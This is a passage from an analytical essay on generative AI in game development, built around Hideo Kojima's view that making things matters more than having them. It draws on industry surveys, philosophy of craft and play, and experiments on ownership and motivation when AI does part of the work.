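| Generating assets, such as images or models | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players meet in the game | 5% | 2% |

Kojima expects AI to take over execution first and perhaps ideas later. In January 2026, workers at studios and elsewhere in the industry used it four times as often for research and brainstorming as for making assets. Japanese online game companies, all of which use generative AI, were keenest to use it to analyse players' preferences and behaviour, according to Automaton's *Generative AI use among Japanese online game companies at 100%*. A year earlier, content planning had been a top use. These uses suggest that studios are bringing AI into planning before it has taken over execution. AI is still not the creative lead, since a designer who asks it for ten ideas and rejects nine makes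 the decision.

Reluctance explains part of the pattern. Artists were the most hostile of the large professions in GDC's January survey, and 64% of those in visual and technical arts called generative AI bad for the industry. A designer in California wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." If others do the same, the surveys undercount AI use.

Using AI even for early or temporary work can quickly cause a public dispute, as happened at two game studios. In December 2025 Swen Vincke, head of the Belgian studio Larian, told Bloomberg that his staff used generative AI to explore ideas and develop concept art, although the finished game would contain nothing generated. Players and artists objected, and in January he said the studio would stop using AI for concept art. The French studio Sandfall had used AI-generated textures as placeholders for human-made ones in *Clair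 Obscur: Expedition 33* (2025). A few remained in the released game, and although the studio replaced them within days, the Indie Game Awards later withdrew two prizes.

Outside the studios, some people already leave nearly all the work of building a game to AI. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes how, by August 2026, players were posting playable demos they had built by prompting language models. Many of the demos resembled well-known shooters. They are far simpler than a four-year production, but their makers did no modelling, animation or programming by hand.

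### A team of a hundred

Kojima said executors would have to move to creative work, but a single game may not have room for all of them. Suppose a team of 100 makes one game, with 10 creative leads and 90 executors, and AI takes over half of the execution. The game now needs only 45 executors, which leaves 45 people with nothing to do. If they all became leads, the game would have 55, and nobody has yet run a game that way with much success.

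The studio could instead make more games. At 55 people per game, 100 people could make about 1.8 games, which would need 18 leads. Eight executors would become leads and the other 82 would keep executing. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of automation, assuming every game still needs ten leads.

| Execution done by AI | People per game | Games needed to employ all 100 | Leads among the 100 | Executors who become leads |
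|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.8 | 18 | 8 |
| 90% | 19 | 5.3 | 53 | 43 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

So everyone moves up only if AI does all the execution and the studio makes ten times as many games. Players have limited time for those games, and an owner may prefer to keep the savings. However, the model assumes that games stay the same size, which they never have. Since Kojima's sixteen-colour days, better tools have made each artist faster, and studios have used much of the gain to make bigger games with bigger teams. If that happens again, many executors will keep their jobs and continue to do the same kind of work.

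A third way to advance is to leave and work independently. Someone who could never afford a team may be able to lead a small game with AI doing the work of a staff. Haddick reports that 837 of the developers in CESA's survey said AI expanded creativity and 738 said it lowered technical barriers. A solo developer in Germany told GDC that using AI was acceptable for anything too large for one person and a few freelancers, because not making the game would be worse. Some people don't go independent by choice, though. Teachers told GDC that more students were making independent games or starting studios in response to the poor job market.

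### Commissions and jobs

The clearest evidence that AI has displaced people who carry out creative work comes from freelancing, where clients can stop ordering at any time. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for image creation on a large online platform fell by 17% compared with jobs less exposed to AI after image generators arrived. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, and those that remained were more complex and better paid. This gives Kojima some support, since the remaining work may demand more judgement. But having fewer jobs at a higher level is worse than what he described, at least for people who do not get one.

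In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had lowered the value of their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be smaller. The survey is also nearly three years old, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

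The effect is much harder to find in studios. In GDC's January report, 17% of respondents had lost their jobs in the previous twelve months and another 11% in the year before that. Almost half of everyone laid off had not found another job. These figures alone don't show that AI caused the layoffs.

GDC asked people affected by layoffs to name up to three reasons their companies had given. Restructuring was the most common at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each, a cancelled project at 32% and a change of strategy at 31%. Six percent named automation or AI. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people stayed home and played more, and then demand weakened. BCG (2025) described the industry as only now emerging from that slowdown.

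A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real one. "Restructuring" could cover a plan to replace artists with software, and when GDC invited people to explain the layoffs in their own words, their answers included AI tools, mismanagement and greed. But the timing and scale of the layoffs suggest that AI was not the main cause. The layoffs followed a boom in hiring, and few studios appear to use AI for enough finished art to account for so many jobs. AI may also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people who lose their jobs. A programmer in India complained to GDC that investors wanted their money back from games to put it into generative AI.

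Creative work doesn't appear to protect people from layoffs, either. Game designers and writers, who are closer to the ideas than most, had the highest layoff rate in the past year at 20%, while people in business operations had the lowest at 8%.

Layoff counts also leave out the jobs that studios never advertise. If a lead uses AI for sketches that a junior would have drawn, a junior goes unhired without anyone being laid off. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to look for this effect across the American economy. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Their best-known examples are software developers and customer service staff, so the result applies more directly to game programmers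 than to artists.

The data on games covers only one point in time. GDC surveyed about 50 students, and 74% were worried about their prospects. They mentioned the lack of entry-level jobs, displacement by AI and competition from experienced people whom studios had laid off. One had been applying for internships for three years. Of 105 teachers, 87% expected the state of the industry to hurt their students' chances of a job or had already seen it happen. Competition from laid-off senior artists would make it hard for junior artists to find work even without image generators, and these answers can't separate the effect of layoffs from the effect of AI.

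### Learning to lead

If studios hire fewer juniors, they may later have too few people qualified to be leads. An art lead who can tell that a coat will tear apart when the character runs has usually built coats that did. She also knows how long a change takes and how to explain it to the person making it. She learned much of this while a studio paid her to carry out the work.

Surgery has already been through something similar. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane compared how trainee surgeons learned in ordinary and robotic operations. In an ordinary operation, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's help, so the trainee gets practice. With a robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and many trainees mostly watched. A minority became skilled anyway, often by practising in ways their hospitals did not officially approve. Trainees took part less because involving them had become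 slower and riskier than operating without them, not because surgeons wanted to stop teaching.

A busy art lead with an image generator is in much the same position. Other entry-level work at studios is also at risk. Testing is a common way into the industry, and 76% of quality assurance workers told GDC they had less than ten years' experience. Some AI users now give part of that job to software. In the November survey, developers named loss of skills among the harms of generative AI, according to PC Format's *40% twórców gier korzysta z generatywnej AI* (2026). A game design student in Illinois had earlier told GDC that using AI would work against the point of being at school, which was to learn how to make games.

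Kojima's own career, however, is a reason to doubt that beginners should start with execution. He joined Konami in 1986 as a planner, unable to program, and was directing *Metal Gear* within about a year. Film students also direct short films before they have spent years holding lights. A beginner who can finish twenty small games with AI in the time one used to take gets twenty chances to decide what a game should be and see whether players agree. That may teach leadership faster than painting barrels for someone else's game, though nobody has yet followed such beginners long enough to know.

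Beginners who leave the work to AI don't gain the knowledge needed to see that a result is wrong. One teacher in Panama lets students use AI for code as long as they can explain how the result works and why, so they still learn something with less effort. Studios could also preserve some learning by paying juniors to make things that AI would make faster, in the hope of having good leads in ten years. But a rival could then hire those leads without paying to train them, so each studio has a reason to leave the training to others.

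## Why making something can matter more than having it

Kojima's worry is about the enjoyment people get from making things. A junior artist who paints barrels for a game gets a wage and some training, and she may also enjoy the painting. A studio has no reason to record that enjoyment in its budget or in its plans for finding future lead artists.

Process value is what a maker gains from making something, apart from owning or selling the result. Product value is what the finished work is worth to its maker, a buyer or an audience. If a potter found on her doorstep the exact bowl she had been about to make, she would have all of its product value, and anything she still missed would be process value. A restaurant that had ordered bowls would miss nothing if they appeared the same way, because it wanted only the finished bowls.

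The restaurant benefits from a faster way to make bowls, but a potter who likes throwing clay values the time she spends doing it. A machine that saves her nine hours in ten takes most of that time away, unless she uses the saved hours to make nine more bowls. So Kojima can welcome shorter schedules and worry about the fun of making without contradicting himself.

His claim is also only about what makes drawing fun. In the English that GamesRadar+ quoted, he said, "Getting a finished picture is not what's fun about drawing." Someone can agree with that and still care a great deal how the picture turns out.

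### Aristotle and the half-built house

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates activities that are complete at every moment from those that are incomplete until they reach their end. Someone seeing a thing has already seen it, but someone building a house has not yet built it, and stops building once it is built. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he makes a related distinction between making, which aims at something beyond itself, and doing, which aims at acting well. He also writes on the first page of that book that when an activity has a product separate from itself, the product is by nature better than the activity.

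On a plain reading, this counts against Kojima, because shaping a clay pot is making, and Aristotle would rank the pot above the shaping. But an afternoon at the wheel can be described in two ways. The potter is making a pot, and she has not done that until the pot exists. She is also using a skill and feeling the clay rise between her fingers, which is as complete after a minute as after an hour. If the pot cracks in the kiln, she has failed to make a pot, but she has still used her skill and felt the clay. Scholars dispute whether Aristotle would have accepted both descriptions, but late in the *Ethics* he says that people who are fond of building get better at it because they enjoy it.

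Aristotle writes that every craftsman loves his own work more than it would love him if it came to life, and poets most of all, since they dote on their poems as if they were children. He explains that people exist by being active, and a finished work is in a way its maker's activity in lasting form. If he is right, it is hard to separate wanting to have a thing from wanting to have made it.

### Collingwood on craft and art

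The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that a craftsman knows what he wants to make before he makes it. A joiner cuts wood to the measurements he has for a table, and if the table comes out a different size, he has made a mistake. Collingwood thought philosophers since the Greeks had wrongly treated art as a craft of this kind. An artist, in his view, starts with a feeling she cannot yet identify and finds out what it is by expressing it, so a poet has no plan to check her poem against.

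One of Collingwood's examples is a sculptor who plays with clay and finds it turning into a little dancing man under his fingers. Collingwood saw no reason to think the figure was less a work of art because nobody had planned it. He did not claim that artists never plan, or that an object cannot be both craft and art. A portrait painter can deliver the likeness a client ordered and make art while doing it.

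Kojima distinguishes people who have ideas from people who carry them out. That division fits Collingwood's description of craft, in which planning comes first and execution afterwards. It fits less well if a composer finds the song by trying and failing, as Kojima says he likes to do, because there is no finished idea at the start for someone else to carry out.

Two of Collingwood's claims are also hard to reconcile. He held that a tune can be complete in the composer's head, and that writing it down is secondary. By that reasoning, a painter could imagine a picture and leave the painting to a machine. But later in the same book he says that a painter sees very little in a subject beforehand compared with what she comes to see while painting it. She paints partly in order to see, so at least some of the discovery happens through the physical work of painting.

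### Suits and Nguyen on games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there and drop it in, but she accepts rules that forbid this because they make the game possible.

C. Thi Nguyen developed the idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some players want to win because winning matters to them. Others, whom he calls striving players, take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. This reverses the usual order, in which people choose a means because they want the end. Striving players still have to try in earnest. In the party game Twister, where players tangle their limbs on a mat, falling over is the funny part, but only if everyone was trying to stay up.

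This fits the model kit well. The builder wants the wings straight and gets annoyed about a missing piece, though she could have bought the model ready-made and may put it in a cupboard afterwards. A striving player's suffering and enjoyment can also come from the same difficulty, which makes sense of something Kojima said on his podcast after the Tokyo interview. He repeated that making games is more fun than playing them and added, "While suffering, I think you'll catch glimpses of me enjoying it", according to GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear Solid creator Hideo Kojima "might look like" he's suffering*.

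Making a commercial game is not itself a game in Suits's sense, because most of its obstacles, such as having to paint the backgrounds, have been necessary. Once AI can paint them well enough, an artist who does it by hand is choosing an unnecessary obstacle, as a golfer does. That might suit her, but an employer has no obvious reason to pay for it.

### The model kit and the song

Kojima mixes two arguments in his examples. The first is that making things is enjoyable, and it rests on the kit, the jigsaw and Lego built from instructions, which leave the builder only the fun of assembly. The second is that people discover what a work will be by making it. He draws this from drawing and composing, where trial and error also determines the result. The clay pot could support either argument, depending on whether the potter is making the tenth bowl of a set or playing about like Collingwood's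 sculptor.

The enjoyment argument concerns only the maker, and it would hold even if the machine's version were better. The discovery argument is partly about the finished work, since the song a composer reaches after thirty failed attempts is probably not the one he would have asked a machine for on the first day. This is hard to reconcile with Kojima's concession that a machine is good enough for anyone who only wants a product, because if the failures shaped the song, listeners also lose something when nobody goes through them.

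AI hardly threatens the fun of building a model kit. Factories could always have sold the models assembled, but people kept buying them in pieces. The enjoyment of making something is at risk when someone else is paying for the result and wants it by a deadline.

Discovery is more vulnerable to AI, because AI changes how an artist finds a picture even when she is working only for herself. The artist who prompts for a courier in a flooded street still works by trial and error. She rejects pictures, and she may see from one of the four results that the courier looks better small. But she will not discover while drawing the coat that it hides the arm holding the lantern, because the software has already placed the arm by the time she sees the picture. A defender of prompting can fairly answer that photographers discover a good deal by choosing one frame from dozens on a contact sheet. The loss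 is therefore one of degree. The artist who prompts can still make discoveries by judging whole pictures, but she misses most of those that come from making one.

If artists and audiences found excellent AI pictures as surprising as pictures somebody had worked out by hand, that would count against the discovery argument, at least in its strong form. No number of such pictures could refute the enjoyment argument.

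### Building Lego for less and less money

If the act of building were all that mattered, builders would not much care what happened to the model afterwards. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) came close to testing this in *Man's search for meaning*. They paid 40 male Harvard undergraduates to assemble Bionicles, Lego figures of 40 pieces that fit together in only one way. Each man's only decision was when to stop. He earned $2.00 for his first figure, $1.89 for the second, and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the rate reached two cents and stayed there.

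For half the men, the finished figures stood in a growing row on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the man built the next one, then handed him back the same pieces. The researchers named this condition after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The men with the growing row built 10.6 figures on average, compared with 7.2 in the Sisyphus condition.

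Both groups made the same movements for the same pay, and the experimenter kept a visible count for both, so the difference came from what happened to the figures. Ownership cannot explain it, because the men did not build the figures to take home. They seem to have wanted something to show for the work while they were doing it, which counts against the idea that builders care only about the activity.

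However, this experiment counts less against Kojima than it first appears to. The men's willingness to work for a falling wage shows how much they wanted to be paid, but nobody asked them how much they enjoyed the work. Watching a stranger dismantle one's work is also rather insulting, unlike taking apart one's own Lego, and the researchers themselves compared pointless tasks to a show of power.

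Among the men whose figures stayed up, fast builders made far more figures than slow ones, as one would expect, since each figure took them less time. In the Sisyphus condition, the link between speed and output was weak. Ariely and colleagues suggest that the men in this condition had become disenchanted and stopped weighing time against money.

In a duller task from the same paper, 104 students at MIT searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for pay that fell with each sheet. Students completed an average of 9.03 sheets when the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. The average was 6.77 when he put each sheet on a pile without looking, nearly as low as the 6.34 when he fed it straight into a shredder.

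Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and Dunfield (2013), in *Motivation, money, prestige and cheats*, gave the letter task to 60 Spanish students. (Prelec had also worked on the original.) The students handed in almost the same number of sheets in the three conditions, averaging 8.80, 8.20 and 8.15. But those whose work the experimenter ignored had completed only 47% of their sheets, or about four, compared with 99%, or about nine, when he checked them. The replication failed on the original measure. Students did still do less work when nobody looked at it, but the obvious explanation is that they could get away with it.

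Nazarova and Laurila (2015), in *The effect of task meaning and peer effects on labor supply*, ran a Norwegian version in which the experimenter either acknowledged the sheets or crumpled them up. With 122 observations across four conditions, they found no significant effect on the number of sheets. They also cite a study by Bäker and Mechtel that did find one. Neither replication used Lego, so neither directly contradicts the Bionicle result, but that result deserves some caution because it comes from two groups of 20 men.

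Pascual-Ezama and colleagues then measured intrinsic motivation, the desire to do an activity for its own sake rather than for a reward. They gave word searches to people who had ranked them either first or last among four kinds of newspaper puzzle. Extra money or prestige raised motivation only among those who liked the task. Bonuses may therefore work less well at a studio that removes the enjoyable part of a job, although results from word searches may not apply to work such as painting backgrounds.

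### What people will pay for their own work

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave some students a plain black IKEA storage box to assemble and others the same box ready-made, then asked everyone to bid for it. Students who had assembled the box bid 78 cents on average, and those who had only inspected one bid 48 cents. Nobody had chosen the colour or design, so the extra 30 cents came from the work of assembling it.

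The gap was wider with origami. People offered 23 cents for the paper frogs and cranes they had folded themselves. Other people offered five cents for the same objects, and 27 cents for ones folded by experts. In a small follow-up, folders expected strangers to pay about as much as they would themselves, so they apparently mistook their fondness for quality.

A third experiment tests Kojima's claim more closely. Working in pairs, 118 students each received a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. Some got a set that was already assembled, some built theirs, and some built theirs and then took it apart. Everyone bid on their own set and their partner's.

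| What the student had done | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

The students in the last row had built the whole set and could have rebuilt it quickly if they had won it, but most of the extra value was still gone. In a fourth experiment, people who had finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while people whom the researchers had stopped two steps short bid 59 cents. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour makes people value a product more only when they finish making it.

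This doesn't refute Kojima, even though the finished thing matters a good deal. A bid measures product value, which is what people would give to keep the box, and not whether they liked building it. Someone could love folding a crane and offer nothing for it, just as most people would offer nothing for a jigsaw they have just completed. But the experiments do show that making something raises the value of having it. If so, a person who gets a picture without making it may miss the value of making it, and the picture will probably mean less to her as well.

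The IKEA effect has held up better than the letter task. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found it again and traced it to the maker's feeling that the work is their own. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies and found that making or customising a thing raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish strong results over weak ones lowered the figure to 0.38.

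Pelled also found that letting people customise the product made almost no difference overall. The largest effect, 0.75, came from physical objects that people assembled without designing anything. Digital products gave 0.63 when people customised them, but only 0.29, which could be chance, when people just put them together. So people can become attached to something they built by hand from instructions, without contributing any ideas. Kojima expects executors to move up to creative work, and this result suggests that some of them would lose a reward they already had. The figure for customised digital products is more encouraging for people who make choices on a screen.

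Believing that you made something may be enough to make you value it more. In *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain*, people either clicked buttons to colour a shoe on a screen or watched the computer do it. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the shoes they believed they had created, though they had not especially liked those shoes at the start. People can evidently feel ownership without doing the work that normally produces it, which is one reason researchers now run similar experiments with AI, as in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026).

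### Directing people and prompting

Kojima calls prompting boring, but the commands he imagines giving a computer in DoNews' transcript, to make something and then to change it, are what a director tells people all day. If he has enjoyed that for forty years, it is hard to see why it should become dull when a computer takes the instructions.

Kojima's refusal to take finished songs from musicians illustrates most of the reason making something can matter more than having it. When he and a musician work side by side, the music can change the game, and neither of them knows at the start quite what they will make. In Collingwood's terms, that is closer to art than to craft. Collingwood wanted playwrights and composers to treat performers as collaborators, and disliked their habit of giving performers detailed orders.

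Kojima works with actors in much the same way. He first tried to direct his Los Angeles shoot through dozens of phones, monitors and tablets, and found that he could not do it properly. The phones would have been enough for sending orders and approving results, but he needed to stand in front of an actor and say where to begin a movement and where to let the emotion out. Two-way video screens solved the problem.

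This answer implies that ordering work from people is dull too, which Kojima may not want. In his example of what isn't composing, someone asks another person for a song and nods when it arrives. So he is distinguishing ordering from working together. A modeller at his studio who receives a drawing and returns a coat is taking an order, while an artist who spends all afternoon masking, repainting and redrawing part of a picture with AI is doing something closer to what Kojima does with an actor. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper about work that people make together with AI, likewise argues that specifying, selecting and editing can produce a sense of ownership, provided those decisions really shape the work.

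An AI system could behave more like a collaborator than the one Kojima described. It could ask what the song is for, or suggest that the scene would be better silent. Kojima himself once called AI a friend. But unlike the AI, a musician would have her own reasons for wanting the music to go one way, and she could walk out. Directors do not always enjoy this independence, but it is part of why the result can surprise them.

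The better reply to the objection concerns the people the director works with. When Kojima gives the music to a musician, he gives up the pleasure of composing it, but she gains that pleasure. Working together also need not reduce what each person gets from the work. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, British and Indian children valued a monster more after building it, and it made no difference whether they had built it alone or with someone else. If Kojima gives the music to a computer, his own day may hardly change, but nobody gets the pleasure of composing it, assuming the software enjoys nothing.

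### Chess, photography and drawing by hand

The other objection is that AI doesn't stop anyone from drawing. A computer beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player, yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Photography took most of the trade from painters of miniature portraits in the mid-nineteenth century, but people still paint portraits. If people draw because they enjoy it, they can still enjoy it when a machine also produces pictures, and only those who need to sell their pictures have lost anything.

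Suits's and Nguyen's work supports this objection. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so no machine for putting balls in holes could damage golf. Likewise, a machine that makes drawings couldn't damage drawing for someone who draws for the sake of it. The objection seems to succeed against the enjoyment argument, at least as it applies to hobbies.

The argument that making something can matter more than having it is weaker for people who draw for a living. Professional chess players kept their jobs because the public pays to watch two people struggle, and tournaments forbid them to consult a computer. A game studio, however, sells the finished game, and most of its customers never see who painted the barrels or how. Photography, which put miniature painters out of work, is therefore a closer parallel than chess.

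Losing the paid work also costs more enjoyment than the objection allows. An artist who paints for 40 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, gets 1,840 hours of it. If she takes an office job and paints for four hours every weekend, she gets about 200, and needs nine years to match one of the old ones. She will probably be a worse painter too, and some pleasures come only with skill. (A paid artist has deadlines and barrels, of course, and some people enjoy drawing more once nobody is paying them.)

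Some kinds of creative work can't continue as a hobby. A person can draw alone in the evening, but she can't spend two years filming actors and working with a composer unless somebody expects to sell the result. AI may let her make a large game by herself, and she may love doing it, but she will not get from it what Kojima says he gets from working with musicians.

Drawing by hand might not feel the same once everyone knew that a machine could produce the picture in seconds. Suits worried about this. Near the end of *The Grasshopper* he imagines a utopia where machines supply everything, and people build houses and do science only as games. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which these people decide that a life of mere games is not worth living, and begin to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are more valuable than those built by machines. The men in the Sisyphus condition also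 lost heart, but they were watching someone destroy their work, which is worse than knowing that a copy exists.

Kojima's own example is the best reason to doubt that hobbies would suffer this way. Everyone who builds a model kit knows a factory could have assembled it faster and more neatly, and they build it anyway. But a background painter in a studio with a good image generator would be trying to earn a living from work a machine could do faster, which hobbyists don't have to do.

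## What experiments show about enjoyment when AI does part of the work

A background painter whose studio buys a good image generator may spend her days correcting its pictures instead of painting her own. Kojima would find that a bit boring, but he may not be typical. Researchers have tested how AI affects enjoyment by giving people a short creative task, varying how much of it AI does, and asking them afterwards how it felt.

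### How researchers measure enjoyment

After the task, participants usually rate how much they agree with a series of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are averaged. Researchers measure intrinsic motivation with statements about whether the task was interesting or fun, and boredom with statements about whether it dragged. In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) measured the sense of ownership with statements such as "I feel like this artwork belongs to me." They measured flow, which means being absorbed in an activity, with statements such as "I was deeply immersed during the creation process."

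According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a sense of ownership can come from controlling a thing, knowing it well and putting something of oneself into it. Writers in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt a text was theirs if it contained their own ideas, if they had done the writing, or if they were proud of it.

Several of the AI experiments measured whether people felt the work was their own, not whether they enjoyed making it. Someone who fills in her own tax return may feel that the work is hers without having enjoyed it. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about Kojima's worry than they appear.

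If researchers assign people to groups at random and one group gives clearly higher ratings, the way that group worked probably caused the difference. Ratings in these experiments mostly vary by about a point between people, so a one-point gap between groups is large. But a questionnaire after one task cannot show whether a feeling lasts, and some participants will guess what the researchers hope to hear. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci used a test that such guesses are less likely to affect. He left people alone with a puzzle and some magazines and timed how long they kept playing with the puzzle. Researchers could do the same with a drawing tablet and an image generator, but the AI experiments described here used ratings and interviews.

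### Going back to working alone

The best-known result comes from four experiments with more than 3,500 people in all, reported by Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email, brainstorming or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both without help (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

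AI improved the work, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer, according to *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, the researchers' summary for managers. But when people who had used ChatGPT moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed roughly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout.

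On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would lower a score of 5.0 to about 4.5. Percentages are an awkward way to describe ratings, though, because the same half-point is a bigger percentage of a low score than of a high one. For example, a rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3.0 is a 20% increase.

Enjoyment dropped after people stopped using AI, and that timing matters more than the size of the drop. Braun's headline says AI makes employees bored with their jobs, but the experiments show that working alone felt duller after working with AI, not that working with AI is dull. People's sense of control fell while they used ChatGPT and recovered when they worked alone, just as their enjoyment declined, so people can regain control of a task and still like it less.

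Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes away the most demanding part of a task, which is often the stimulating part. This explains why the first task might have been dull, but it doesn't quite explain the second task, which should then have been a relief. Perhaps people notice effort more when they have just watched software do similar work in seconds.

If the effect carries over to leisure, it weakens the objection that AI doesn't stop anyone from drawing. An artist who prompts AI all day at work might find drawing by hand slow when she gets home. But the participants had not chosen their second task, and few people enjoy writing emails, so the effect may not extend to activities people do for their own sake. The researchers advise managers to schedule demanding solo work first and AI-assisted work later in the day.

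### Picking, prompting and starting by hand

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing what Kojima described, a person ordering a picture from a computer. In each of two experiments, 300 people in China used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make a digital artwork about future cities living in harmony with nature. The table gives average ratings out of seven.

| What the person did | Ownership | Flow |
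|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Wrote a description of an artwork, without AI | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| Picked one of the AI's pictures | 3.14 | 3.16 |
| Prompted, chose styles, tried again and picked | 4.60 | 4.49 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Led the work, with a few suggestions from AI | 4.41 | 4.11 |
| Prompted, chose styles, tried again and picked | 4.86 | 5.05 |
| Picked or confirmed the AI's picture | 3.88 | 3.69 |

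Ownership and flow mostly rose and fell together, and both were lowest among people who only picked a picture. Kojima's imagined user does more, rejecting the result and asking for another. People who worked that way were about as absorbed as anyone in the first experiment and the most absorbed in the second. Prompting apparently did not bore them, though most had little experience of art.

However, the experiment lacks the comparison Kojima would care about, because the people who worked without AI only wrote down an idea for a picture and did not draw anything. The task and questionnaire together took 10 to 12 minutes, which leaves little time to get tired of prompting. The computer logs also recorded an average of 3.2 prompt changes, style choices and edits for people who could supposedly only pick a picture, so either the software gave them more freedom than the design allowed or it counted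 something else.

An experiment in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tested Kojima's division of labour, in which people have ideas and an AI carries them out. In it, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. Some students could only accept or reject what ChatGPT produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Others came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. A third group worked with ChatGPT throughout.

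Students who could only accept or reject were the least satisfied. Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". In their essays about the experience, this group expressed less pride than the other students. Students who kept control of the ideas and handed off the drafting expressed about as much pride as those who worked with ChatGPT throughout.

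This seems to count against Kojima. If most of the pleasure were in carrying out an idea, students who handed over the drafting should have missed it. But they were writing for course credit under time pressure, and for many of them, drafting a thousand words was probably the dull part. Someone who writes because she likes making sentences would be giving up more. Even in this group, one student complained that the draft "just didn't have my voice".

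The evidence on satisfaction is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In their stricter test, Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the first day, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The finding on pride comes from a language model's coding of the essays, and a person checked only a fifth of them.

People who already have a skill seem to lose more when AI takes over. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 Chinese university students had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece of cyberpunk music. Half had at least six years of formal training, and the rest had two years or less. At the lowest level of automation, AI suggested chords or continued a short passage. At the middle level, it supplied phrases for the student to rework. At the highest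 level, it produced the whole piece and the student could make one small change.

Between the lowest and highest levels, ownership fell from 5.23 to 3.82 among students with training and from 4.92 to 4.03 among the others. Both groups' sense of control over the result also fell, again more among the students with training. He did not measure enjoyment, so some students may have had fun listening to a piece they did not feel was theirs. But the result matters for Kojima's claim because he is speaking about creators, and the experiments with beginners may understate what creators lose.

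Who starts the work also affects how much people feel it is theirs. In *PeerPen* (2026), people used AI to help write supportive messages to others with mental health difficulties. One participant felt most like the author when writing first and letting AI strengthen the message. Another had mostly edited the AI's drafts and wished the AI had edited theirs instead. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which writers felt less ownership when AI supplied the ideas. Having AI suggest whole paragraphs may improve the text, but with a similar loss of ownership.

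*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested ways to get people to write longer prompts before AI wrote a short story for them. When submitting a short prompt took extra time or hand movement, people wrote longer ones and felt more ownership of the stories. When AI suggested ways to expand the prompts, they became longer still, but ownership did not rise any further, apparently because the extra words were not the writer's own.

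### Liking the tool but feeling less in charge

Ownership and enjoyment also don't always rise and fall together. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo editor that turns a request such as "more dramatic" into a set of sliders, already moved to suggested positions. Six professionals and six intermediate users edited pictures with it and with a version in which they had to choose the controls themselves.

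The 12 participants rated their enjoyment at 17.3 out of 20 with AI and 15.6 without, but felt less in control with AI. Eleven preferred the AI version overall. Four thought the picture was more their own when they had chosen the controls, one thought the opposite, and seven saw no difference. The rise in enjoyment was barely statistically significant, and the researchers also tested several other ratings, so it could easily be due to chance. The overall preference is harder to dismiss, though some of it may be due to novelty.

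More surprisingly, participants took about 17 minutes either way, but made 26 manual adjustments a minute with AI and 11 without it. AI had taken over the search for the right control, and they spent that time on more editing. One said the tool was "saving you from trial and error", which Kojima said he does not want to lose. But searching a menu for a slider is a different kind of trial and error from writing thirty versions of a song, and someone can happily give up the first and keep the second.

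Surprises sometimes came from the AI too. A participant who had asked for grass got a Swedish lake, liked it and kept it. Another got "a little hooked" on the suggestions and admitted to thinking less.

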